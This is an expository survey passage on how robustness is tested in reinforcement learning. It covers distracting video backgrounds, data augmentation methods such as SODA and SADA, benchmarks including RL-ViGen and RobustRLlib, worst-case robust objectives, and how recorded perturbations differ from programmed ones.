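An encoder can learn to ignore the backgrounds it trained with and still react to new ones, so a robustness score depends on which backgrounds the agent has already seen. In 2018, Zhang and colleagues gave this as one of their reasons for using photographs and videos, which come in large collections that researchers can split between training and testing. Plain simulators offered no obvious way to make such a split, and researchers treated changing a simulator's settings between training and testing as transfer learning, a separate subject.

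### When a split is fair

A fair split keeps the test pictures out of training. It also draws them from the same kind of source as the training pictures, because otherwise a low score may only mean that the test was harder. Even a fair split tests only the part of the task that the pictures supply.

The two image tasks from 2018 kept each dataset's official training and test split, and they meet these conditions well. Their difficulty also comes entirely from the images, so memorising every training digit doesn't help a policy with a new one.

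The Atari tasks do not test unseen variation, because their training and test backgrounds came from the same 840 driving videos. The videos are Kinetics clips of about ten seconds each, so the set totals a little over two hours, and an agent that trains for longer sees the same footage again. Setting aside 100 of the clips for testing would have kept the test backgrounds unseen.

The overlap can only have made the test easier, so it does not weaken the finding that agents did badly in many of the games. But if an agent did well, it would be unclear whether it had learned to ignore traffic in general or only those 840 clips. Even a proper split of the videos would have tested generalisation only to new backgrounds, because the game itself would have stayed the same.

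### Three protocols

Later benchmarks differ in what they let the agent see before the test:

| Protocol | Backgrounds in training | Backgrounds in the test | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared videos | Recordings | The same recordings | Atari with driving videos |
| Held-out videos | Recordings | Other recordings of the same kind | VIBES on the Distracting Control Suite |
| Clean training | The simulator's plain scene | Recordings | The DMControl Generalization Benchmark |

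When training and testing use the same background videos, the score measures how well an agent can learn a task despite visual distractions. Testing with videos held out from training also measures whether the agent has learned to ignore such distractions in general.

No amount of clean training can teach an agent which visual features will stay reliable when the background changes, even though it looks like the strictest protocol. Suppose a pole always stands in front of the same pale wall. One policy tracks the pole's angle, and another compares the number of dark pixels in the left and right halves of the image. If both choose the same pushes in training, they earn the same return, so nothing in the agent's experience favours either policy. Replacing the wall with a video would break the policy that counts pixels but not the one that tracks the angle.

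An agent that passes such a test therefore succeeds partly because its designers supplied something beyond the plain task. They may have altered the training images, started from a pretrained vision network, or built in an assumption about which part of the image matters. Whether the test variation counts as unseen depends on what they supplied.

### The DMControl Generalization Benchmark

Hansen and Wang (2020), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning by Soft Data Augmentation*, introduced the DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which follows the clean-training protocol. Agents practise five DeepMind Control Suite tasks in the default scenery for 500,000 steps. The testers then run the fixed policies at four levels:

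- **Colour, easy and hard.** The background, the floor and the robot change colour at random, more strongly at the hard level.
- **Video, easy.** Natural video replaces the sky, but the floor stays.
- **Video, hard.** Natural video replaces everything behind the robot, including the floor.

On Walker Walk, four methods scored as follows:

| Method | Colour, easy | Colour, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard |
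|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAD | 636 | 400 | 606 | 56 |
| CURL | 645 | 445 | 556 | 58 |
| PAD | 687 | 468 | 717 | 93 |
| SODA | 811 | 692 | 768 | 381 |

RAD is the SAC algorithm trained on randomly cropped images, and SODA is Hansen and Wang's own method. PAD keeps adjusting its encoder during the test, so its scores are not strictly zero-shot.

Both video levels use natural footage, yet RAD dropped by 550 points between them, so how much of the image the video covers evidently matters a great deal. Hansen and Wang also found that the older methods tended to rely on features such as shadows, which correlate with reward in training but may be missing in the test. When video replaces the floor, the robot's shadow disappears too. Some of the drop may therefore come from losing such features rather than from the distraction of the video.

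Natural video was not always harder than programmed colour changes. RAD scored lower with video in the sky than with strong colour changes in three of the five tasks, but it scored higher on Walker Walk.

### Rehearsing with photographs

SODA owes much of its score to data augmentation, which means altering the training images so that the agent learns to ignore such changes. Hansen and Wang introduced a form called random overlay, which blends an unrelated photograph into the agent's view:

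$$\tilde{o} = (1-\alpha)\,o + \alpha\,\varepsilon$$

Here $o$ is the original image, $\varepsilon$ is the photograph, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A pixel with brightness 200 on the robot's leg becomes 150 if the photograph has brightness 100 at that point. The photograph shows faintly across both the robot and the background, as in a double exposure.

Strongly altered images can make reinforcement learning unstable. In SODA, the policy therefore learns only from ordinary images, with no more than light cropping. The altered images serve a separate exercise for the encoder, which has to predict from the altered image what a slowly updated copy of itself produces for the original. The training loss is

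$$\mathcal{L} = \left\lVert \frac{\hat{z}}{\lVert \hat{z} \rVert} - \frac{z^{*}}{\lVert z^{*} \rVert} \right\rVert^2$$

where $\hat{z}$ is the prediction and $z^{*}$ the target. It reaches 0 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction, that is, when the photograph has made no difference.

An agent trained in this way practises in a plain simulated scene but also sees many natural photographs, which may have prepared it for the test videos. The photographs come from Places, a collection of 1.8 million images of varied scenes. Hansen and Wang do not name the source of their test videos, so readers cannot tell from the paper alone whether the two collections overlap. The comparison is easier for *VIGOR* (Park, Myung and colleagues, 2026), which also blends in photographs from Places. It cites the Distracting Control Suite for its test videos, which suggests that they come from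 DAVIS, a collection of short clips that usually follow a moving person, animal or vehicle, whereas Places consists of still pictures of locations.

The overlay also looks different from the test videos, since it is half transparent and covers the robot, while they are opaque, move, and stay behind the robot. But both contain the edges, textures and colours of natural photographs, which the plain simulator lacks. Clean training with overlay is therefore close to the held-out protocol, with a far larger set of training images than the 840 clips of 2018.

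Hansen and Wang's own results help to show how much the photographs contribute. They also tried random convolution, which passes the image through a random filter and mainly changes its colours and textures. These are the averages over the five tasks at the easy video level:

| Training | Random convolution | Random overlay |
|---|---|---|
| Policy learns directly from altered images | 277 | 743 |
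| SODA | 583 | 810 |

RAD, which uses neither kind of alteration, averaged 521 points. Random convolution did more harm than good unless it was used in SODA's separate training task. With photographs in the training images, SODA scored only 67 points more than the simpler method, whereas replacing convolution with photographs raised SODA's own score by 227. For natural video, the choice of training pictures mattered more than the change in algorithm.

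The test scenes are still new, so an agent that had only memorised the photographs would gain nothing from them when a different scene appeared. Hansen and Wang also found that overlay helped with random colours, even though a blended photograph looks little like a recoloured room. At the hard colour level, SODA with overlay averaged 826, compared with 568 for RAD.

This reply is right about the scenes. The colour result is good evidence that the benefit extends beyond video, but weaker evidence of robustness to unforeseen changes. Blending in a photograph at half strength tints the robot and the floor, so these agents also had some practice with changed colours. Their designers knew that the test would change the scene's appearance without moving any objects, and they chose an augmentation that does the same.

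### Rotated and shifted images

Changes that move things around in the image show how much depends on what counts as unseen variation. In *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024) studied why SVEA, a leading augmentation method from 2021, failed on rotated and shifted images.

An SVEA agent has two networks on top of a shared encoder. The critic estimates how much reward an action will bring, and the actor chooses the action. SVEA uses altered images only to train the critic, because altering the actor's images as well tends to destabilise learning. The actor is supposed to benefit through the shared encoder. If the critic's training teaches the encoder to produce the same output for a recoloured image as for the original, the actor receives the same input for both.

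A convolutional encoder records where in the image each local pattern occurs. Recolouring a leg leaves the pattern in the same place, so the encoder can learn to ignore the new colour. Rotating the image moves the pattern, which changes the encoder's output and gives the actor an input it has never trained on.

Almuzairee and colleagues' own method, SADA, also gives altered images to the actor. To keep learning stable, it still calculates the critic's targets from unaltered images, and the critic evaluates the actor's action using the unaltered image.

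They tested both methods on DMC-GB2, their extension of the DMControl Generalization Benchmark. It has twelve levels. Six change appearance, through colour, video or both, and six change geometry, through rotation, shift or both. Agents trained in the plain scenery with six kinds of strong augmentation, three for appearance and three for geometry. On Walker Walk, they scored as follows, with DrQ, which uses only small random shifts, for comparison:

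| Method | Colour, hard | Video, easy | Video, hard | Rotation, hard | Shift, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrQ | 265 | 390 | 36 | 133 | 36 |
| SVEA | 667 | 788 | 264 | 154 | 58 |
| SADA | 825 | 791 | 270 | 799 | 641 |

On the video levels, SVEA and SADA were almost equal. Although SVEA had trained on rotated and shifted images, it was barely better than DrQ under rotation and shift. Over all six tasks, SVEA averaged 527 at the appearance levels and 232 at the geometric ones, while SADA averaged 658 and 690.

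A second experiment trained the agents with geometric augmentation only. On Walker Walk under hard rotation, SVEA then scored 228 and SADA scored 729. SADA's five runs varied widely, with a standard deviation of 367, about what four runs near 910 and one near 0 would give. The closest rival, a DrQ agent that learned directly from the altered images, scored 416, and SADA's score was not significantly better than every rival's. In the first experiment, SADA scored 799, which was significantly better than every rival.

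According to Almuzairee and colleagues, the weakness had gone unnoticed because existing benchmarks mostly tested changes of appearance. This describes the DMControl Generalization Benchmark fairly, since none of its four levels moves anything in the image. It fits the Distracting Control Suite less well, because that benchmark had included camera changes since 2021 and they hurt agents' performance.

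SADA's success is also a case of rehearsal, and a plainer one than photographs and video, because its training images included rotations of up to 180 degrees and the test also rotated the images. Its score of 799 is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle a kind of change missing from its augmentations. SVEA's failure is more informative because both methods had the same rotated images to learn from. The comparison shows that training on a kind of variation does not help unless the part of the agent that chooses actions also trains on it.

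### Overfitting to a benchmark

Holding out test videos protects against an agent that memorises its training data, but not against researchers who choose their methods by the test results. Suppose a laboratory tries 20 variants of a method that all have a true average score of 700, and their measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 30. The best of the 20 will typically score about 756. If the laboratory publishes that score, it reports a 56-point improvement that does not exist. The same happens across a field when many groups compare ideas on one public test and publish those that score best.

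Methods can also come to depend on features that all the tasks in a benchmark share. Yuan and colleagues warned in 2023 that the field was at risk of overfitting to its benchmarks, and noted that researchers sometimes treated the DMControl Generalization Benchmark as a gold standard. Their own benchmark, RL-ViGen, covers a wider range of tasks (driving, indoor navigation, robot arms, dexterous hands and locomotion) and of changes (appearance, lighting, camera view, scene layout and the robot's body). They put eight algorithms into one software framework, because small differences in implementation can alter scores considerably, and tested them after training in unaltered environments.

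No method led everywhere:

| Test | Best method | Yuan and colleagues' explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Driving in changed weather and light | SRM | It trains on images with random bands of coarse or fine detail removed, and rain and darkness change the amount of detail |
| Indoor navigation | PIE-G | Its vision network had already learned from ImageNet, a large photograph collection |
| Dexterous hands | PIE-G | The same network picks up small details |
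| Large changes of camera view | SGQN | It learns which pixels matter to its decisions, which helps it locate objects |

SGQN is the clearest example of a method that fits one type of benchmark. It separates a robot in the centre of the picture from an irrelevant background, which suits the Control Suite, where a camera usually keeps the robot in view. In the driving and navigation tasks, the agent looks out from its own position and does not appear in the picture, and SGQN did poorly. Testing only on the Control Suite would not have revealed this weakness, even with carefully held-out test videos.

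PIE-G also raises the question of whether pretraining counts as rehearsal. It does not blend photographs into the training images, but its vision network was pretrained on a vast number of photographs from ImageNet. This helped in indoor scenes and in tasks involving hands, but less in dark driving scenes, which contain little of the fine detail found in most ImageNet pictures.

Every method performed badly on some changes. Agents that had learned to drive on highways did badly on narrow roads, in tunnels and at roundabouts. Agents that had learned to control one robot arm did badly with a different model of arm. Unlike a distractor, a new road layout or arm can change the right action, so learning to ignore irrelevant details does not help.

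### Scores in October 2026

*VIGOR*, from late 2026, also uses the clean-training protocol. The method builds on TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a world model without reconstructing images and uses it to plan three steps ahead. A distracting background can distort the agent's compressed state, and because the model predicts from that state, the error can grow with each step.

VIGOR shifts every training image by a few pixels and blends a photograph into half of them. It trains the world model to make the same predictions with or without the photograph, using the compressed states of later images without photographs as targets. Another loss term, adapted from SODA, keeps the encoder's outputs for the two versions of an image similar.

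Park and colleagues compared nine methods on six Control Suite tasks and on four robot-arm tasks from Robosuite, with ten training runs each. The table gives the average returns of six of them under distraction:

| Method | Control Suite | Robosuite |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR | 778 | 132 |
| SRM | 752 | 92 |
| SVEA | 726 | 83 |
| SimGRL | 710 | 40 |
| DreamerV3 | 635 | 64 |
| TD-MPC2 | 599 | 40 |

VIGOR's lead over SRM is small but clear in the Control Suite. In Robosuite it is 44 per cent, but nearly two thirds of VIGOR's total there comes from one task, inserting a peg into a hole. On another task, placing a nut on a peg, VIGOR averaged only 16 points in episodes of up to 500 steps. Without the highest and lowest quarters of the results, the lead shrinks to 16 per cent and the margins of error overlap.

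The Control Suite average covers seven kinds of distraction: the colours of the robot and the background, video, the position of the camera, and the position, colour and movement of the light. Only the video is natural signal, and it is the only kind on which VIGOR was not first or close to first. SimGRL did best at the hard video level, scoring about 0.79 on a scale normalised to 1, while TD-MPC2 scored about 0.05. SimGRL's training adds varied backgrounds to every image, which prepares it for this kind of distraction. Its advantage did not carry over to Robosuite, where it scored no better than TD-MPC2, which has no special protection against distractions.

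VIGOR's robustness to natural video depended on having natural pictures in the training images, as SODA's had six years earlier. Park and colleagues argue that VIGOR's robustness does not depend on the type of augmentation, because it also did well on average over three tasks when they replaced the photographs with random convolution or with SRM's removal of detail. But in their breakdown by type of distraction, the version with random convolution kept up when colours changed, while its performance dropped sharply with video backgrounds.

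They also rotated the simulated camera, a change none of the nine methods had trained on. Every method's performance dropped sharply, and none controlled the robots reliably. Some of this loss was unavoidable, because in the pole-and-cart task the rotation sometimes moved the whole apparatus out of view. SADA had handled rotation in 2024, but it had trained on rotated images. Rotating a flat image is also a simpler change than moving a camera around a scene, which alters perspective and hides some parts of the robot behind others.

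## Changing the simulator's physical parameters

Another line of robustness testing changes how the robot responds to the agent's commands, whereas moving a camera changes only what the agent sees. The tester makes a leg heavier, a floor more slippery or gravity stronger, or adds random errors to the agent's observations and actions. All of this variation comes from numbers in a program, and the agent usually receives the positions and speeds of the robot's joints instead of images.

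### The robust objective

A robust decision process has an uncertainty set of possible dynamics in place of a single one. In practice, the members of the set often differ only in a few physical parameters. If $\mu$ is one of these, such as the friction of the floor, and $U$ is the range of values it may take, the worst-case objective becomes

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\mu \in U} J(\pi, \mu)$$

Suppose that a walking robot can learn to take long strides or short ones, with these invented returns:

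| Friction, relative to normal | Long strides | Short strides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 450 | 720 |
| 1.0 | 950 | 800 |
| 1.5 | 900 | 700 |
| **Average** | **767** | **740** |
| **Worst case** | **450** | **700** |

Long strides fail on a slippery floor, while short strides do worst on a sticky one. The objective selects short strides because their worst-case score is 700, compared with 450 for long strides, even though they score 150 points lower on a normal floor.

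Domain randomisation draws new values for the simulator's parameters at the start of each training episode and trains for a high average return. If the three frictions are equally likely, it would lead to long strides instead, because their average return is 767, compared with 740 for the alternative.

The answer also depends on $U$. If the designer considers only frictions of 1.0 and 1.5, the worst cases are 900 for long strides and 700 for short strides, so even the cautious objective favours long strides. If the real floor is slippery, the robot then earns 450, which is 270 less than with short strides.

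Designers accept the cost of caution because the worst-case objective comes with a guarantee. Let $\mathcal{P}$ be the uncertainty set and $P^{*}$ the dynamics of the real system. If $P^{*}$ belongs to $\mathcal{P}$, then

$$J(\pi; P^{*}) \;\ge\; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi; P)$$

since no member of a set can give less than the set's minimum. In the example, a robot with short strides earns at least 700 on any floor whose friction is one of the three values. A friction of 0.7 is not covered, because nobody has checked that the return doesn't dip between the tested values. So the guarantee requires both that the designer has found the true minimum and that the real system lies inside the set.

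### How testers build the perturbations

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) started from nine difficulties that keep reinforcement learning out of real systems, including delays, safety limits and limited practice time. They modified the DeepMind Control Suite with perturbations that imitate many of these difficulties and released the result as the Real-World RL suite. For example, a buffer between the agent and the simulator imitates a delay by holding back each action, observation or reward for a chosen number of steps.

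Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained two of the strongest algorithms of the time on four tasks, for 30,000 episodes at each setting. Returns fell as they raised the delay of actions or observations from 0 towards 20 steps. Delayed rewards did less harm. On most tasks, returns dropped markedly only when rewards arrived about 100 steps late, though returns on the humanoid task dropped at shorter delays. The agents also coped well with random numbers added to their observations as distractors, and still reached their best performance on three of the four tasks. But when the researchers combined several kinds of perturbation, both algorithms failed quickly, even at mild settings.

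These scores mostly measure how well agents learn under difficult conditions. The agents trained with the perturbations present, and the researchers did not run a separate test. They reasoned that a real system has no separate training environment.

Robust Gymnasium, the 2025 benchmark by Gu and colleagues, can apply perturbations throughout training and testing or only in the test. It covers more than 60 tasks, from landing a simple spacecraft to controlling a humanoid with two dexterous hands. Its disruptors work in four modes:

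| Mode | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random disturbance | The program adds noise | Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 on every observation |
| Adversarial disturbance | An opponent picks the change that should hurt most | A language model rewrites the agent's observations |
| Internal shift | The robot's own body changes | Hopper's torso length varies between 0.3 and 0.5 |
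| External disturbance | The surroundings change | A second robot arm gets in the way |

A tester can apply a disruptor at every step, at intervals or once per episode. Conditions can also drift. In one version of the four-legged Ant task, gravity in episode $i$ is

$$g_i = 14.715 + 4.905\,\sin(0.5\,i)$$

so it swings between the Earth's 9.81 metres per second squared and twice that value, while the wind changes in step with it.

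Gu and colleagues report their results as learning curves, usually from three to five training runs. On HalfCheetah, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observations or the actions. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise grew, especially when the agent had trained without noise. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, did significantly worse on Ant when gravity and wind varied, and on Hopper when torso and foot length varied. Part of the loss on Ant may be unavoidable, because a robot that weighs up to twice as much may run more slowly however well it adapts.

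In the adversarial mode, a language model receives the agent's current observation and its latest two rewards, and is asked to return a slightly altered observation. When the changes were limited to between 0.2 and 0.8, the language model reduced PPO's return on Ant more than random noise from the same range did. Attacks every 100 steps did more damage than attacks every 500. Both the language model's changes and the random noise are harsh tests because the range contains only positive numbers. Even the random noise raises a reading by 0.5 on average, while the Gaussian noise on HalfCheetah averages zero.

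Perturbation did not always lower the score. PCRPO, an algorithm for tasks with safety limits, did better on a two-legged walker when trained with noise than without it. Gu and colleagues suggest that a suitable amount of disturbance in training may improve overall performance.

### Robust algorithms compared with ordinary ones

The broadest comparison so far is RobustRLlib, which Chen and colleagues released in October 2026. It contains 17 robust algorithms and six ordinary ones, and covers 273 perturbation configurations. The main comparison uses 220 of these, another 44 isolate single kinds of perturbation, and the last nine include combinations. In the main comparison, 212 configurations change the physics, for example through gravity, limb size, motor strength, friction or wind, and the other eight alter the agent's actions. The headline result therefore provides little evidence about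 robustness to faulty sensors or unfamiliar scenery.

Chen and colleagues sort the configurations into four levels by their distance from normal conditions:

| Task and parameter | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three walking and running robots: gravity, body or motor strength | ±10% | ±20% | ±30% | ±40% |
| Racing car: grip of the track | ±10% | +20% | −20% | −30%, −40% |
| Reaching arm: motor strength | −60% | −80% | −90% | +100% |

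The levels rank the conditions within a task, but the same level does not represent the same amount of change in every task. For example, the reaching arm loses more of its motor strength at Q1 than the walking robots do at Q4.

Robust methods scored higher on average than ordinary ones at every level, but the scores of both groups fell as the changes grew. The robust methods' scores fell further, so their lead shrank from 10.3 points at Q1 to 5.1 at Q4, where a user would need it most.

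Part of the robust methods' lead also comes from the ordinary algorithms they build on. Chen and colleagues therefore compared robust methods with their own base algorithms as well as with the average of all six ordinary methods. Online methods train in the simulator, while offline methods learn from a fixed set of recorded experience.

| Family of robust methods | Gain over own base algorithm | Gain over average ordinary method |
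|---|---|---|
| Online, changed learning rule | +5.5 | +9.5 |
| Online, changed training environment | +6.6 | +9.6 |
| Offline, changed learning rule | +3.8 | +2.9 |
| Offline, changed training data | −0.1 | +7.6 |
| Offline, learned model that generates possible futures | +2.5 | +9.8 |

The last family has the largest gain over the average ordinary method, but all three of its members build on IQL, a strong offline algorithm. They gain only 2.5 points over IQL itself, and the margin of error includes zero. The online gains are clearer, but two of the three online methods with a changed learning rule trained for about 5 million steps, while PPO, their base algorithm, trained for 2 million. Some of the 5.5 points may therefore come from the extra training. Chen and colleagues kept this difference because the methods' original evaluation had it too.

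The 44 isolated perturbations show whether a method does best against the kind of change it was built for. All use Hopper, with 22 settings for online methods and the same 22 for offline ones. Among online methods, domain randomisation combined with SAC, which targets changed dynamics, did best on dynamics and also on delays. ATLA-SA, which trains against an opponent that falsifies its observations, did best on observation errors and also on action errors. Among offline methods, the leader varied by kind of perturbation.

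Chen and colleagues conclude that a method's intended target does not determine where it performs best. The online results support a milder version of this, since both leading methods performed best on their intended target and on another type of change as well. A user who chose by intended target would have picked the right method for changed dynamics but would have had no reason to pick it for delays. The ranking comes from a single robot, and Chen and colleagues say that it depends on the task and the exact perturbation.

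Combined perturbations were much harder than single ones. One test in Hopper changed friction, mass and motor strength, and added pushes, motor noise and delayed actions. The strongest online and offline robust methods both scored less than half of their normal scores. The same happened with a robot arm that had to push an object.

### What exact control makes possible

A major advantage of programmed changes is that a tester can trace a failure to its cause. In the Hopper test, Chen and colleagues also applied each source of trouble alone. The changes in physics lowered the score most, but a delay of one or two control steps, or 8 to 16 milliseconds, still lowered it by about two thirds. They explain that a late action makes a balancing robot fall, whereas a steadier machine would only move more slowly. An engineer who learns this knows to work on the delay before collecting more varied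 floors.

The tester knows exactly how much each parameter has changed and can increase the change in small steps until the policy fails. Another laboratory can repeat the test from a few numbers and a random seed. Testers can also create as many test conditions as they want, since simulating a new robot requires only a new list of parameters.

A simulator can also record harm that the return leaves out. In a drawer-opening task for a robot arm, Chen and colleagues changed friction, mass, damping and delays beyond the ranges used in training. A PPO agent trained with domain randomisation opened the drawer in 99.6 per cent of episodes, but it exceeded the limit on joint strain in all of them. An agent trained with SPiDR, a robust method that also trains agents to respect such limits, opened the drawer just as often and stayed within the limit in 84 per cent of episodes.

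The size of a change, even when measured exactly, need not reflect how much it matters to the agent. Chen and colleagues tested π0.5, the large robot model that had mostly memorised object positions in *LIBERO-VPro*, on a task in which two arms insert a battery into a computer mouse. The strongest blur altered the images by only 13 per cent but cut the model's performance to a third of its normal level. A change in brightness altered the images seven times as much and had almost no effect.

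### Whether the real system lies inside the set

The guarantee of the robust objective is worthless if the real system lies outside the uncertainty set, and designers seldom know which parameters will turn out to be wrong. An early experiment examined what happens when a designer guards against changes in a few parameters and others change too. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies against the worst simulator they could find within a fixed distance of a reference simulator:

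$$\max_{\theta} \min_{\phi}\; J(\theta, \phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\Big[W_2^2\big(P_{\phi}(\cdot \mid s,a),\, P_0(\cdot \mid s,a)\big)\Big] \le \epsilon$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the simulator's physical parameters, $P_0$ for the reference dynamics and $\epsilon$ for the size of the uncertainty set. $W_2$ is a version of the Wasserstein distance, the measure of effort also used in bisimulation. Its squared form multiplies the amount of probability moved by the square of the distance. A limit of 0.01 therefore allows dynamics that are always off by 0.1, or dynamics that are off by 1 once in a hundred steps. Abdullah and colleagues chose this measure because a usable model may often be slightly wrong and occasionally very wrong, but cannot often be very wrong.

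Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the algorithm holds the policy fixed, tries random variations of the physical parameters, estimates which direction lowers the return most, and shifts the parameters in that direction, up to the limit. In the second, PPO improves the policy in the resulting simulator.

During training in the main experiment, the algorithm could change only the friction of the floor and the density of the robot's torso. Abdullah and colleagues then tested the policies on 1,000 simulated robots, varying 11 parameters for Hopper and 21 for HalfCheetah, including the density, damping and inertia of individual parts. On Hopper, most of the robust policy's returns were around 3,000, compared with about 1,000 for ordinary PPO. On HalfCheetah, most were around 4,500, while PPO's were spread almost evenly from low to high. Returns rose further when the algorithm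 could change all of these parameters during training.

Guarding against two kinds of change therefore gave considerable protection when many others occurred. This is encouraging for designers who have to leave some parameters out of the set. However, the test also varied friction and torso density, which the policy had trained on, so part of the gain came from those parameters. The baseline was also an algorithm not designed for robustness. Abdullah and colleagues could not obtain the code for a rival method that samples many simulators and trains on the worst of them, so the experiment does not show whether searching for the worst case works better than drawing simulators at random.

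How robust ordinary training appears depends on the task. An easier test, balancing a pole on a cart, varied the pole's length from 0.3 to 3.0, including lengths deliberately chosen outside the uncertainty set. The proposed method did best, but PPO also kept its full return of 1,000 over a broad range of lengths, so someone who tested only this task might have concluded that ordinary training was robust enough.

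The set of worlds a policy prepares for can also be too large. Abdullah and colleagues first represented the dynamics with neural networks, which gave the search for the worst case so much freedom that it found impossible worlds, such as one in which the pole's angle changed while its turning speed did not. Preparing for such worlds reduces a policy's performance for no benefit, so they restricted the search to the simulator's own parameters, which always produce valid motion. Even then, the robust policies for Hopper and a two-legged walker coped with a wider range of torso densities but gave up some of the return available in familiar conditions.

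Their distance limit is also weak because it applies to an average over situations that the robot reached by acting at random. A hopping robot that acts at random soon falls over, so the average probably includes few moments of steady hopping. The dynamics could therefore differ from the reference by more than the limit suggests in the situations where a good policy spends its time.

Designers choose ranges of very different widths. In the main RobustRLlib comparison, domain randomisation on the three walking and running robots draws gravity, body and motor strength from 0.9 to 1.1 times normal. The Q1 tests use the ends of that range, so only Q2 to Q4 test this method outside its training conditions. For the combined tests, Chen and colleagues borrowed ranges from robot projects that had to work on real hardware. The Hopper ranges come from a humanoid project and keep the mass of each body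 part between 0.81 and 1.17 times normal. The ranges for the pushing arm come from a 2018 project by Peng and colleagues and let joint damping vary from 0.02 to 1,800 times normal.

Measurements on the real machine are a better basis for the choice than guesswork. For the battery task, Chen and colleagues used logs from the physical robot, which showed a delay of 83 milliseconds and errors of 0.020 radians in the commands. Both values correspond to the second of the four test levels, so the tests include delays and errors both smaller and larger than the real ones. But logs can show that a real robot lies inside the uncertainty set only for quantities that the simulator represents. A simulator that treats every limb as rigid has no parameter for how far a limb bends, so a robot with a flexible leg lies outside the set, however wide the ranges for mass and friction are.

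## How realistic perturbations differ from parameter changes

A perturbation can come from the real world and still be one that an agent would never meet there. For example, street video can be used as the background for Pong, although the game isn't played in front of moving traffic. Changing a simulated robot's mass only takes a line of code, but it represents a situation that a walking robot may well face, since it may have to carry extra weight.

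### Origin and realism

A perturbation is recorded if its content comes from measurements of the real world, such as camera frames. It is programmed if a formula or a random number generator produces it. It is realistic if the agent could plausibly meet it where people intend to use it. All four combinations exist:

| | Could occur in deployment | Could not occur in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| **Recorded** | Scans of real rooms behind a robot arm built for indoor work | A driving video behind Pong |
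| **Programmed** | A robot 10 per cent heavier than its model | Gravity that swings between one and two times the Earth's |

The swinging gravity comes from Robust Gymnasium, by Gu and colleagues.

How realistic a perturbation is depends on how the agent will be used. *One Agent per Zone* (2026) trains heating and cooling controllers on a New York weather year, then tests them on the same year with programmed noise added and on weather files from Arizona and Washington State. If the controllers will only be used in New York, the noisy year is the more realistic test.

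Recordings can also lose realism when pasted into a simulator. The sunlight in a video does not fall on the simulated robot, and in the Distracting Control Suite, people walk backwards whenever a clip plays in reverse.

### One walking robot, two kinds of test

The two-legged walker from the DeepMind Control Suite appears in both kinds of test. Stone and colleagues put video behind it and left its physics unchanged. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses a version in which each random seed sets the shape of the torso and feet, the range of the knees and ankles, the damping and inertia of the motors, and the friction of the ground. Its agent receives joint readings rather than images.

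| | Video behind the walker | Changed body or ground |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the decision process | Observation function $\phi$ | Dynamics $T$ |
| Best action in a given state | Stays the same | Often changes |
| Number of dimensions | Thousands of pixel values per frame | A short list of numbers |
| Correlation between factors | Strong within the picture | Usually none |
| Structure over time | Changes at every step | Usually fixed for an episode |
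| Range known beforehand | Only as a list of clips | Yes |
| Tracing a failure to its cause | Difficult | Change one number at a time |

*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) calls a perturbation visual if it changes the robot's initial images, and behavioural if an expert would act differently. One perturbation can be both. To see why a heavier walker needs different actions, suppose its lower leg weighs 3 kilograms and has its centre of mass 0.2 metres from the knee. Holding the leg level requires a torque of

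$$\tau = mgd = 3 \times 9.81 \times 0.2 \approx 5.9 \text{ newton metres}$$

If the leg is 10 per cent heavier, the torque needed to hold it up rises from 5.9 to 6.5, and a policy that still applies 5.9 lets the leg sink. Playing a video behind the walker doesn't change the required torque.

Some parameter changes have no effect, though. A walker's foot grips as long as the ratio of horizontal to vertical force on it stays below the coefficient of friction. If this ratio peaks at 0.4 during the walker's stride, reducing the coefficient from 1.0 to 0.6 makes no difference, but reducing it to 0.3 makes the foot slip.

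Video varies in far more dimensions than the simulated bodies do, but testers sample it much more thinly. The Distracting Control Suite uses at most 60 clips, whereas the study with changing bodies draws 11,000 bodies and reserves 1,000 of them for testing.

Real changes also tend to occur together. *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (Batista, Aravecchia and Pradalier, 2026) studies a boat that collects floating waste. As its net fills, the boat's mass, resistance to turning and drag all change. A simulator that draws these values independently will rarely produce the same combination. If five quantities each take a harmful value in a tenth of episodes, independent draws make all five harmful at once in one episode in 100,000, but a common cause could do so in one in ten. A video preserves correlations within the picture,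 such as a cloud dimming every surface together, but loses those between the picture and the physics, such as rain making a floor slippery.

An agent can see a new background in its first image, but it has to move before it can detect a change in its body. A policy with memory can then adjust if the body stays the same for the rest of the episode. *RoboAda* (2026) tests robot policies on physical changes that are invisible until the robot acts, including weakened joints and objects that look normal but are 100 times heavier. With one joint reduced to 80 per cent of its torque, an unadapted policy planned the right route but ran out of time.

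Programmed changes can be measured on an exact scale, but the difference between two videos can't. If the walker falls when a particular clip plays behind it, the cause could be the clip's colours, edges or motion, and a tester has to alter the clip to find out which. The altered clip is partly programmed, so finding the cause usually makes the test less natural.

Several rows of the table describe how designers usually build benchmarks rather than necessary differences. A programmer can make masses drift during an episode, link friction to the floor's appearance, or use recorded data to control the dynamics.

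### An argument against relying on programmed tests

Many researchers suspect that robustness to programmed changes is weak evidence of robustness to natural ones. The argument can be set out in three premises and a conclusion:

1. A programmed test covers only changes that someone thought of and that the simulator can represent.
2. An agent that copes with these changes has mostly learned to handle those particular changes.
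3. Deployment brings other changes, often several at once.
4. A high score under programmed changes is therefore weak evidence about natural variation.

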